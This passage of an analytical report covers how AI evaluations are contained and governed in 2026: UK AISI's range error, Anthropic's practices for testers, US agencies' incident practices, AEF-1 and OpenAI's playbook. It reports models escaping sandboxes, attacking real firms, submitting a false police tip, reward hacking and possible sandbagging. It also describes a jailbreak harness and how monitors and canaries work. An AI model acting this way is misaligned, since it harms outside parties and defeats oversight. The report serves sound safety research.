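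Containment is therefore the better default, and UK AISI now agrees. Its October follow-up, UK AISI (2026), says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. The realism argument still supports exceptions. If agents need the internet mainly to fetch tools, an evaluator can supply the tools in advance or allow connections to a short list of sites. Even limited access needs safeguards, though. In July, OpenAI's models escaped through the internal service that supplied their software packages.

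### The December setup error

On 1 December, UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, with their safeguards off, took control of the simulated company network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute built the range with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the NCSC helped review its security architecture.

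The institute disclosed that it had misconfigured the range's router, which let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network. They could then reach protected internal services, including the domain controllers that manage accounts and permissions, without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, a stage of the attack they were supposed to complete themselves.

The router was part of the simulation, and UK AISI did not describe any contact with outside systems, so the error is not evidence that the new internet controls failed. It is more relevant to the third change. Mistakes in the July prompt had made a solvable task look impossible, whereas the December mistake in the network made a hard task easier. Confirming that the intended route works, as the institute promised to do, would not necessarily reveal a shortcut.

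The range took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), so work on it probably began before the July incident, and some of the design may be older than the new process. But the range went into use with a faulty router even though a specialist company and a government security agency had both helped with it. The same kind of mistake at the boundary of a test environment could let a model out. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* makes the general point that a test's scope can be correct while its environment is wrong.

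The error also makes the results harder to interpret. UK AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", and the models could have done better with bigger budgets or human help. But the router gave them a head start, and no human or AI defenders were responding to the attack. The finding that the models could do original security research against hardened systems is largely unaffected, but the results are weaker evidence that they could have broken in from outside without the error.

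### Who checks a state evaluator

UK AISI wrote its new rules, decided when it had met them and lifted its own pause. No law required it to do any of this. UK AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) states that the institute is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers, though the practices it helps to develop could later inform formal standards.

The NCSC has the expertise to find faults in the institute's security, but it belongs to the same government and helped to make the changes. A review by METR would be more independent, though not fully, since the institute is one of METR's donors. In August, the institute announced that it intended to work with METR on a review and that they were still settling the scope. It also promised to audit its past evaluations for similar behaviour. As of 17 November, the institute's index of posts listed neither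 a METR review nor a separate report on the audit.

Parliament can ask questions in public. De Zoete wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, but the parts of the letter that ITPro reported were about which models the institute could test, not how safely it tested them.

The companies can impose a more direct sanction by withholding their models, which UK AISI gets through voluntary agreements. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1 before releasing it on 1 September. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back new models until US authorities had tested them. By October, the institute was testing the latest generation again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, conceded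 that a country reliant on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed" about how permanent any outcome was.

None of the reported reasons for withholding models involved the July incident. Withdrawing access is a poor way to hold an evaluator to account, because a company that can refuse a careless tester can just as easily refuse one whose findings it dislikes.

The institute did much better on disclosure. It published the number of runs, the number that went wrong and the models responsible a week after the alert, and followed up with a technical investigation in October. Anthropic published its own analysis the same day and gave the same count of nine bad runs in 43. Irregular has never given a total. The institute also reported the router error together with the results it affected, so readers could take the error into account from the start.

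## Written controls for high-risk tests: Anthropic's conditions and the US agencies' key practices

UK AISI wrote its new controls for its own staff, but two other sets of written controls were meant for other organisations. Anthropic published the first on 31 August 2026, for every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. Three US government agencies published the second on 16 October, for both AI companies and evaluators.

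### What Anthropic asks of outside testers

Anthropic singled out these testers for two reasons. First, the models they receive lack the filters that block malware development and similar work in released versions. Second, hacking tests reward persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and testers run them many thousands of times. The practices apply in full wherever a partner runs hacking tests with its own agents, its own sandbox (an isolated computing environment) or its own harness (the software through which a model acts). They do not apply to customers who use safeguarded models such as Claude Fable 5.

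The basic rule is to run these tests in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The only outside connection should be to the API through which the tester reaches the model, and the tester should verify this before every evaluation. This check would have caught Irregular's open connection.

Testers should also keep their API keys, the credentials that give access to the model, outside the sandbox. Anthropic gives no separate reason for this. Presumably the worry is that a model with a key could run more copies of itself unmonitored, since the US agencies also warn operators about unmonitored use of a model.

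A correctly configured sandbox can still have an unknown flaw, as OpenAI learned when its models escaped and broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic therefore wants partners to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox before the real test, first by analysing the configuration and then by trying to get out. People should supervise this closely, with the internet off and ideally a second sandbox around the first, and should tell the model to stop and report if it succeeds. Anthropic recommends doing this at length, because a way out that a model finds once in a thousand attempts will probably not turn up in ten.

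The tester should also confirm that the task is solvable. According to Anthropic, agents often look for another way to finish when a target is offline or a task is impossible, which makes them more likely to go out of scope. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company after it had trouble reaching its simulated target.

Every prompt should state the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries. Anthropic wants these phrased as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims about the test ("You do not have internet access"). If internet access is on by mistake, the instruction still makes sense, but the claim is false and gives the model a reason to treat real websites as part of the simulation. Anthropic thinks this may have happened in the incidents it reported in July.

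The last practice is to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously, using a monitor that has the scope of the exercise. If a run goes out of scope, the monitor should alert a person and end the run. Anthropic's own classifier for internal tests also blocks suspicious actions before they take effect. A partner's monitor could meet the written standard and still end a run only after an action has done damage.

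Anthropic allows exceptions to the internet ban. If a test needs a live connection, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop runs that go out of scope. This is a reasonable answer to Irregular's argument that sealed tests understate what models can do, although Anthropic has not published a measure of "reliably".

### Request, contract term or condition of access

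Anthropic wrote that it had "asked" testers to commit to these practices. The trade publication eSecurity Planet used firmer wording in *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, reporting that the company "is requiring" them. Anthropic did not attach a contract clause or a penalty for breach, and it did not say how many testers had agreed.

The pause and restart of the tests are better evidence than either verb. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests for "several weeks", according to Reuters, and they resumed with the practices in place. A tester that refused them would presumably not have regained access, so the practices work as a condition of access whatever the contracts contain. The contracts also matter less than they would elsewhere, because Anthropic can withhold its next model from a tester without going to court.

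Evaluators have no comparable power over Anthropic, which is the only source of its unreleased models. Anthropic can replace a tester or release a model without one. A tester that wants more time or fewer restrictions on publishing can threaten to withdraw, but if it does withdraw, it loses the access its work depends on and the model probably goes on sale anyway. Through their own standard, AEF-1, evaluators are trying to set minimum terms together that few of them could obtain alone.

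Nearly every duty in the practices falls on the tester, although Anthropic had contributed to the summer's failures by telling its models that they had no internet access. The practices do not commit Anthropic to warning a partner about a fault that another partner has discovered, or about bad behaviour it has already seen in the model under test. They also contain no rules on notifying victims or keeping records. A rule on records would have been an obvious addition after Irregular failed to give a total for its incidents.

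Anthropic can't tell whether a tester is complying just by controlling access, and it took Anthropic months to discover the break-ins at Irregular. It would have to inspect the partner's sandbox to check the network settings, or else take the partner's word for them.

One company's conditions may still affect how other companies' models are tested. If Irregular builds a better sandbox to satisfy Anthropic, it has little reason to use a worse one for OpenAI or Meta.

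### The agencies' definitions

CAISSI developed the October document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). "Super intelligence", or SI, is the government's current term for AI. An executive order told agencies to use it in official communications, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains. The practices build on NIST's existing guide to handling cybersecurity incidents, and members of a NIST consortium group on agent containment commented on them.

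The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, "particularly pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards", in CISA's words as quoted by The Vanguard USA. These organisations include AI companies' own laboratories.

Their central term is the "SI control incident", which occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise security measures or explicit or implicit rules its operator uses to keep it within its task or under human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take those actions. A "near-miss" is an event that did not become an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. According to the National Law Review (2026), the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas the legal definition of a cybersecurity incident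 treats a computer system or its information as the target. An agent that breaks into somebody else's network causes both kinds of incident.

The definition depends on what the agent did, not on how much damage followed. The attempt to get malicious code into a GitHub project during UK AISI's test would count, even though the maintainer refused the code. An agent exploiting a weakness that a person introduced by mistake would also count. The agencies' other examples are unauthorised financial transactions, messages to outsiders and use of physical machinery.

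Opus 4.7's attack on the real company is a harder case because the model was told to attack a company of that name, so the attack was arguably instructed. The word "implicit" probably settles the matter, since nobody running the exercise intended a real business to be in scope. An open connection that a tester found before any agent had used it would seem to be a near-miss.

### The five stages

The ten practices follow an incident from preparation to reporting, and two of them concern preparation. Operators should give an agent only the access its task requires, discard computing infrastructure after one use where possible, and allow network traffic only to approved destinations through a monitored gateway. They should expect agents to frequently find and exploit configuration mistakes. They should also test the controls, hold drills, set up a channel for outsiders to report problems, and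 assess the risks before starting. Training runs and evaluations should begin or resume only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk.

One risk assessment can cover many runs. That is practical when a tester runs thousands, but a general assessment could easily miss a single badly designed exercise like Irregular's. Anthropic's check before every evaluation is stricter on this point.

Under the two detection practices, operators should monitor the model, the harness, the host computer and the network. Monitoring more than one of these would help in cases like the PyPI incident. Anthropic's reasoning monitors missed that incident, but a network monitor does not need to interpret the model's beliefs. Operators should also place "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm when an agent goes somewhere it should not. They should keep monitors and logs out of the agent's reach, and test the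 monitors as well as the sandbox.

When something goes wrong, the operator should shut down the affected runs, pause similar agents, revoke any credentials the agent obtained and rebuild the compromised environment. It should look for anything the agent left behind, such as hidden communication channels or messages like those UK AISI's agents left on GitHub. It should also preserve the model, the logs and records of the actions its controls blocked. People should verify the key facts, with cross-checks by models from a different family. This advice is meant to avoid relying on a model to review its own family, as Anthropic did when it used Claude for its wide search of Claude transcripts.

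The only recovery practice is to confirm that containment works before restarting. The operator can replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it, and should record what risk it has accepted. If the incident happened during training, the repair should not teach the model to hide similar behaviour. Anthropic had faced this problem in August, when it modified its new classifier for training so that models would have no incentive to evade it.

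Three practices cover reporting. Operators should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those it only passed through to reach another target, and share timelines and transcripts with them. They should make any reports the law requires, and then voluntarily send CAISSI and the NSA an account of what the agent did and why. Where appropriate, they should also inform the public as early as feasible.

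### Outside auditors and enforcement

The agencies also advise organisations to have independent external auditors and evaluators assess their controls, monitoring and methods of detecting incidents. This applies to evaluators as much as to AI companies, so Irregular would need an auditor for its sandboxes, just as OpenAI or Anthropic would for theirs.

But the audited organisation would choose the auditor, and it could withhold an unfavourable report. The National Law Review's account of all ten practices mentions no test of an auditor's independence and no duty to publish the findings.

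The table sets Anthropic's practices beside those of the agencies, as The National Law Review and The Vanguard USA describe them.

| Control | Anthropic's practices for testers | US agencies' key practices |
|---|---|---|
| Network access | None by default except to the model's API; checked before every evaluation | Approved destinations only, through a monitored gateway |
| Credentials | API keys stay outside the sandbox | Minimum access for the task; revoke any credentials the agent obtains |
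| Monitoring | Continuous, covering reasoning, actions and network traffic | Model, harness, host and network; monitors tested and out of the agent's reach |
| Stop conditions | End the run when it goes out of scope | Shut down after unintended activity, control failure or monitor outage; pause similar agents |
| Notification | Alert a person; no rule on telling victims or the public | Tell affected parties, government and, where appropriate, the public |
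| Outside review | None | Independent auditors and evaluators |
| Who can enforce it | Anthropic, by withholding its models | Nobody directly; possibly courts or contract partners |

The agencies ask for more, but their document is voluntary and expressly not legal guidance. In *The National Law Review*, the lawyer Frances Green expects it to become the benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. Somebody harmed by an escaped agent could then argue in court that a careful operator would have followed the practices. This is plausible, but it is a forecast, and a lawsuit would help only after the harm was done.

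Contracts could make the practices binding sooner. Participants in a NIST workshop in May wanted stronger contract terms on incident notification and vendors' responsibilities, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. If a company and an evaluator wrote the practices into their agreement, each could hold the other to them. The company would still have more say over which ones to include.

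### The organisations on the receiving end

A co-founder of the security company Mitiga objected that the agencies had written for the laboratories and neglected their victims. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, he counted roughly 30 accounts from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between July and October of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or evaluation. About half of these incidents reached an outside party. The victims were not training or testing agents at the time, so they were not the document's main audience.

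The criticism is partly unfair. The article itself acknowledges that the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy agents, and that one practice tells laboratories to notify victims. Its criticism is stronger on what victims can do with a notice, because many organisations keep logs for only 90 days. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after an agent breached a government health portal, about a week before logs kept for that long would have been deleted. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May, and by then logs from May could already have been gone. Green's account of the practices gives no deadline for notifying victims.

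The article also criticises the word "uninstructed". If an attacker hijacks an agent by planting instructions, the agencies do not class the resulting intrusion as a control incident. This exclusion makes sense for studying how agents behave when nobody has misled them, and ordinary cybersecurity guidance already covers hijacked systems. It is less helpful to a victim, who suffers the same intrusion either way and cannot tell from it whether someone hijacked the agent.

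His remedies are mostly for businesses that use AI agents, which he advises to keep independent logs for longer, control each agent's credentials and negotiate notification terms with AI vendors. These are sensible precautions, and his company sells security services to such businesses. But a volunteer maintaining code on GitHub, or a firm that shares a name with a fictional target, has no contract with the laboratory and so cannot negotiate such terms. Whether they are notified depends on the laboratory's goodwill or on government pressure. Trump administration officials said on 9 October that they were now requiring AI companies to notify affected parties.

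NIST may fill some of the gap. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that the agency plans to update its general incident guide and is considering a part on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions that may cause harm.

### Anthropic's own evaluations

When Anthropic published its practices for outside testers, it said it was also following them internally. On 9 October, it disclosed another group of incidents, from its own evaluations and internal use. Claude models had run commands on outside servers, submitted real forms and obtained data available only for a fee. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic considered the cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins and described their real-world impact as minimal.

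The best-documented case is a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police site and submitted a form saying it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area". The page described no suspect. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the model's instructions ruled out logging in or sharing personal information but did not forbid submitting forms. The site flagged the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the department's crime centre.

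The model sent the tip on 18 July, before the August practices existed, so the tip cannot have breached them. Anthropic found it on 28 September, 72 days later. Anthropic told the police in the week of its October report, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, and the police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". Anthropic discovered the wider group of cases in late September, according to the White House statement quoted in Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. Press accounts date only the police tip, so it is unclear whether any of the other cases happened after 31 August.

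Even a later date would not necessarily put Anthropic in breach of its August statement, because the practices covered hacking tests and the police tip came from an ordinary web-browsing exercise. Anthropic had also searched its recent internal evaluations in August, but for faulty sandboxes and escapes by unreleased models. Haiku 4.5 was already released, and it had reached the police site through internet access it was supposed to have. Anthropic had reasonably applied its strictest controls to the tests it considered most dangerous, but in other tests it had given models live internet access with much less supervision.

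The October cases also show that clear instructions can fail. A clearer prompt might have prevented the police tip, but in another run Haiku 4.5 was clearly told to stop before the final submission of a form and still submitted it several times, because it expected one more confirmation page. A sealed test with a practice copy of the form would have been safer, though that setup also needs checking. An unreleased model submitted a real government form after its practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it.

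Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. It dropped some public evaluations or moved them offline. The suspension is stricter than the internet access rule Anthropic set for outside testers in August, because it covers every kind of evaluation and outside testers can still ask for an exception.

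The suspension does not cover everyday work inside the company. In one of the October cases, an Anthropic researcher was using Mythos 5 when the model queried a state agency's database without paying the fee. For such use, Anthropic relies on monitoring and on updated web tools that detect and block unsafe behaviour. The blocking tools stopped every reported case when Anthropic tested them, according to ANI's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. The US agencies recommended the same kind of check a week later. It is a useful minimum, but Anthropic already knew what those cases looked like, so the result is weak evidence of how the tools will handle unfamiliar behaviour.

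## Standards for credible evaluations: AEF-1 and OpenAI's playbook

Containment controls protect outsiders from a test, but its results can still mislead if the evaluator had too little time, the model cheated, or the company removed an unflattering finding from the report. Evaluators and OpenAI, a company they evaluate, have each written a standard to address these problems. AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, covers the terms on which an evaluator works, and OpenAI's playbook covers how to design a test and report its findings.

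### The terms of AEF-1

AEF-1's full title is *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, and version 1 dates from December 2025. It applies to one evaluation at a time. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises its conditions as sufficient access, resources, freedom of analysis and openness about methods. SecureBio helped to write the standard and has published its own account of how it meets each part.

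**Access and resources.** The evaluator must at least be able to ask the model open-ended questions, and ideally can also examine its internal workings. The evaluator also needs enough computing power to adjust and repeat its tests, and enough time to be thorough. SecureBio asks for a version of the model as close as possible to the one the company will release, with the same tools, settings and safeguards, and for another without safety filters or safety training. It reports which versions it received.

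**Conflicts of interest.** A company may pay for an evaluation as long as the payment does not depend on the result. SecureBio also does not let developers have organisational or financial control over its work. According to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, anyone who holds shares in the evaluated company, or whose immediate family does, must stand aside. That rule covers direct holdings, so it seems to exclude shares held through an investment fund.

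**Freedom of analysis** means that the evaluator chooses its methods and controls the analysis, interpretation and writing. The narrow right to redact that SecureBio gives developers falls under this heading.

**Openness about methods and results.** SecureBio lists the tests it ran, the software and settings it used, the results, and the dates it had access. If its access was too limited, it explains how that probably affected its judgment of the risk.

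**Sensitive information.** SecureBio withholds protected intellectual property and biological details that could help an attacker. When it removes something, it states whether the removal materially affects the conclusions.

These terms burden the evaluator more than the company. SecureBio had only four days of access to Astra, but it could still follow the terms by disclosing the shortfall. The only consequence for OpenAI was an unflattering sentence in SecureBio's report.

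### Who has adopted it, and who checks

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) cites three early adopters: Transluce for a mental health evaluation, METR for a risk report in May 2026, and SecureBio for its assessments in general. Staff of all three helped write the standard. Their use of it has some value as evidence, but none of the examples is an AI company that has agreed to provide what the standard calls for.

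Adoption of AEF-1 is self-declared. There is no public sign of an auditor, register or complaints procedure, and Kalkar and colleagues note that neither the criteria nor the institutions to accredit AI evaluators exist yet. Readers can check some of the terms from a report, such as whether it gives the dates of access, but not whether a company privately pressured the evaluator or a team member owned shares.

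Adan and colleagues raise a different objection, that AEF-1 assumes the evaluator already has access and applies to a single piece of work. An evaluator could meet the standard this year and still have no means of testing the company's next model. They argue that independence also requires lasting funding and access, and the practical ability to repeat tests. They add that most of the organisations that drafted such standards already had the resources to meet them, so the standards may not suit evaluators with fewer resources.

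### The September open letter

By mid-September 2026, the heads of several frontier companies had called for embedded evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum responded on 18 September with its open letter, which more than 100 people signed in a personal capacity. They included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan. The signatories set five minimum conditions:

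1. Evaluators must be independent and keep full editorial control. Frontier companies must not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on their findings.
2. Companies should embed several organisations with different expertise and viewpoints, and let them publish their disagreements with one another and with company staff.
3. Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak to the company's board promptly and without a filter.
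4. Companies must not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, whether by suing them or by cutting off their funding.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments, except to the sensitive data of customers and other third parties.

Most of these conditions place duties on the company, and AEF-1 has few of those. An evaluator following AEF-1 can report that it had too little access, but the fifth condition requires the company to provide more. The ban on other significant business is also stricter than a rule on disclosing payments. Without the ban, a firm with a large consulting contract could lose that contract over an unfavorable report, even if its evaluation fee was safe.

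The letter would let companies make redactions only for a limited time and only to protect certain interests, but these include "critical interests in intellectual property", which a developer could try to interpret broadly. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes two useful additions. The evaluator would state whether the redactions were material to its conclusions, as SecureBio already does, and a developer that refused a request for information would have to give a specific reason.

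The signatories want conditions like these to be "increasingly standardized, codified, and enforced", and cite AEF-1 as an example of suitable terms. They do not specify who should enforce them, and the letter by itself is not binding. They also see embedding as an addition to other outside scrutiny, and think companies should not use embedding as an excuse to give other researchers less access.

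### Three kinds of claim

OpenAI published *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* on 29 May 2026, before the summer's incidents. It mainly covers the harness, which includes the prompts, tools, memory and retry rules that surround a model. A model may finish a long task in one harness but not in another, so a score reflects both the model and its harness. OpenAI wants every report to state which of three kinds of claim the test supports, because each kind needs a different setup.

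If a claim is about a model's ability, the evaluator should use the strongest harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have. GPT-5.5 did better on OpenAI's simulated networks when the harness used compaction, a way of preserving the important parts of a long working session, so testing without it would have understated the model's ability.

A comparison between models needs the same tasks, scoring and budget for each, with either a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses chosen beforehand. OpenAI's example is METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. When METR expanded its set of tasks and changed its testing software, it reported the changes and retested models so that differences caused by the new method would not be mistaken for changes in the models.

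A test used to support a claim about safeguards should match the attacker those safeguards are meant to stop. UK AISI's experts found a single attack pattern that got GPT-5.5 to answer every kind of malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that applied the pattern automatically and continued the attack after the safeguards blocked a request. A test with simple prompts could have shown that the safeguards resisted amateurs, but it would have revealed little about whether they could stop an expert. OpenAI also warns that a tester with an unrealistically large budget may exaggerate the danger.

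### Budgets and time

The number of tokens (units of text a model reads and writes) allowed in a test can change the result considerably. In UK AISI's cyber tests, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. OpenAI concludes that a score measured while performance is still rising is a lower bound on ability.

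It also recommends reporting the expected cost of a success when a model can try repeatedly. Suppose each attempt costs $50 and succeeds 2% of the time. If the attempts are independent, an attacker pays an average of $2,500 per success ($50 / 0.02). That is little for a criminal group attacking a valuable target, even though a 2% success rate might sound reassuring.

OpenAI calls avoidable underestimates of this kind "a measurement failure". A short access window can cause them, because building a good harness and finding where performance levels off both take time. The playbook lists what evaluators should report about their budgets, including tokens, attempts and running time, but does not specify how many days of access the developer should give them. By OpenAI's reasoning, SecureBio's four days with Astra were a measurement problem as well as an inconvenience.

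### Hazards that distort a score

A test with the right harness and a large budget can still produce a misleading number. OpenAI lists five hazards and wants evaluators to review samples for them in every assessment.

One example is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut that the evaluator didn't intend. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had cheated in some of its successful runs, and not counting those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. The lower figure is better supported, but it depends on the reviewers' judgment about what counted as cheating. It may also be somewhat low, because the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating. OpenAI wants reports to show which successes the evaluator disqualified and why.

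Contamination also tends to raise scores. It occurs when the tasks or answers appeared in a model's training data, or when the model can look them up during the test. SecureBio guards against this by keeping some tasks private and checking whether models do markedly better on the tasks it has shared. It gives developers only summary scores so that they cannot train towards particular questions, but this also means developers learn less from the results.

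Refusals lower the score in a test of ability, so a report should say how many tasks they affected. Broken problems can lower or raise the score, since a missing file makes a task impossible and an answer left in the environment makes it trivial. UK AISI's faulty July prompt and misconfigured December router were mistakes of these two kinds.

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is harder to rule out. Apollo tested GPT-5.5 for it by letting the model know that high scores might lead the developer to remove its abilities or block its release. The model still scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on a third task. But in 52% of the samples, its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised a test of its alignment, compared with none in the control condition. The high scores are therefore weaker evidence against sandbagging than they look, as in Apollo's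 later tests of Astra.

OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it did not try to settle how evaluators should test for misalignment. Two months later, whether a model would stay within bounds during a test became the field's most urgent question.

### What the playbook leaves out

The playbook gives good advice on measurement, and an evaluator could follow both it and AEF-1 without contradiction. AEF-1 requires an evaluator to disclose its methods, while the playbook explains why a reader needs to know about the harness and the budget.

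However, the playbook has no terms on editorial control, redaction or conflicts of interest. Its section on OpenAI's own conduct describes current practice, which OpenAI can change. OpenAI wrote there that it gave evaluators access to models' written reasoning when they needed it to assess deception or sandbagging, and that METR and Apollo had used this access since GPT-5. Four weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to its first users, and Apollo had not been able to read that model's reasoning. OpenAI may have had a good reason, but a reader of the playbook would have expected Apollo to have that access.

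OpenAI also asks capability evaluators to run at least one baseline test of its models in Codex. This is sensible, because many users will work through Codex and a bare interface might understate what the models can do. But it also means that OpenAI supplies part of the setup used to test its own models. Evaluators can limit this problem by treating Codex as a minimum, as OpenAI describes it, and building stronger harnesses of their own.

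### From guidance to a formal standard

OpenAI wrote the playbook partly to influence national and international standards. Several bodies are working on these standards, and their publications so far are mostly general.

In July 2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul, the international network of state institutes (NAAIMES) finished its first guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The guidance is for evaluators who use existing tests that software can grade. It recommends that they first define what they want to measure, then check that the chosen test measures it, is neither too easy nor too hard, and has enough questions to give a statistically meaningful result. It also recommends that they record every change they make to prompts or scoring, and compare automated grades with human judgments on a representative sample.

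That last recommendation addresses a problem the network had encountered in its own work. In a joint test of AI agents in 2025, the automated graders were least reliable in Kiswahili, according to Adan and colleagues. Kenyan researchers had written tasks on fraud and phishing for the exercise, but helping to write a test does not give an institute control over how others score it. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise, and the published record does not show Kenya running any models, though Kenya may have done more than the record shows.

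The guidance does not cover how to interpret results, and it leaves out propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the members' next guidance will focus particularly on agents. Three member institutes have published papers alongside it. Singapore's covers testing a whole AI product instead of the model alone, and France's advises evaluators with few resources to begin with light tests and ask which results would change a decision. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's institute argues for disclosing as much as possible by default but withholding material such as dangerous biological data or methods for defeating safeguards.

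Formal standards are further behind on this subject. ISO and IEC published two relevant ones in 2025, but neither provides a method for testing whether a frontier model can break into a network. ISO/IEC 42005 covers assessing the impact of AI systems, and ISO/IEC 42006 covers the bodies that audit and certify how organisations manage AI. Kalkar and colleagues suggest drawing on both when deciding who may act as an evaluator.

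Besides its outline for a general testing standard, NIST released a draft framework in August 2026 for organisations that want to build their own evaluations. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the framework's four-stage method and gives a comment deadline of 6 October.

The Appia Foundation, hosted by the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports shared software projects, would handle the last step of this route. According to OpenAI, Appia will write open specifications that turn international standards into criteria a third party can check. This could be a real improvement on AEF-1, which has no such checking, but as of 6 December 2026 there was no public sign of a specification. If the formal standard is as general as NIST expects, someone will still have to decide how many days of access are enough or what a company may redact, and Appia could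 end up making those decisions.

### Companies and the rules that judge them

OpenAI is involved at nearly every stage of this route. It wrote the playbook, belongs to the ISO/IEC committee on AI and to NIST's AI consortium, and helped found both Appia and the Frontier Model Forum. The companies also act together through the forum. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the forum asked NIST to add separate guidance for advanced general-purpose models and cited its own technical reports, including one on third-party assessments, as a record of the relevant practices. If NIST agreed, the companies could end up being judged against their own existing practices.

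The usual defence of company involvement in writing standards is that nobody else knows the models as well, and that standards written without the companies would soon be out of date. Formal standard-setting also requires consensus, so one company cannot dictate the text. OpenAI's playbook gives this view some support, since it advises using stronger harnesses and bigger budgets. These make models look more dangerous, which can delay a release, as OpenAI found with Astra.

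This is a good defence of companies' advice on methods, but it is less convincing on the terms of access, where the interests of companies and evaluators conflict directly. A standard that requires evaluators to describe their harness is little burden to a company, but one that guarantees them more days of access and the final say on publication takes up the company's time and reduces its control. OpenAI's playbook omits both length of access and control over publication.

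Kalkar and colleagues worry about a broader kind of influence. They think frontier companies have steered outside evaluation towards catastrophic risks and the models themselves, and away from ordinary harms such as those from software that screens job applicants. They want evaluators to test AI products where people use them. Their organisations work on evaluation and might benefit from a wider market for it, but the gap they describe is real, and neither AEF-1 nor the playbook was designed to fill it.

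### Evaluators' own ties and money

Evaluators are not neutral outsiders either. The pool of qualified people is small and overlaps with the staff of frontier companies. Kalkar and colleagues cite researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington nonprofit, who found "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and company employees. The two groups often share friends, professional networks and ideas about which risks matter. Even an honest evaluator with these ties might overlook the same things as the company.

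A rule against holding shares does not help with this. The open letter's condition on differing viewpoints addresses it more directly, provided that companies choose evaluators who actually disagree. Kalkar and colleagues accept that evaluators may have opinions about AI, but do not want those opinions to determine findings in advance. They suggest checking evaluators' competence with simulated cases mixed into their ordinary work, as some forensic laboratories do. They would also forbid evaluators to sell advice to the companies they assess.

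Evaluators usually respond to conflicts of interest by disclosing them. METR aims to reduce its conflicts where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports on companies. Disclosure helps readers decide how far to trust a report, but it does not make the evaluator more independent. Under Adan and colleagues' test, an independent evaluator must be able to choose which models to examine without the provider's approval and run hostile tests without risking its access. No evaluator of unreleased models can currently do that, even if it takes no money from AI companies.

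Pooled funding would remove part of the problem. Koivula and Tlaie propose that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum would bring together the founding members and provide the first money. Evaluators would then depend less on any one company, but the companies' own industry body would have a large part in setting up the fund. Kalkar and colleagues would make the fees compulsory and have a separate administrator choose and pay evaluators. Neither companies nor evaluators would be involved in governing it. This is a stronger safeguard, but it needs legislation.

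## Evaluators inside OpenAI

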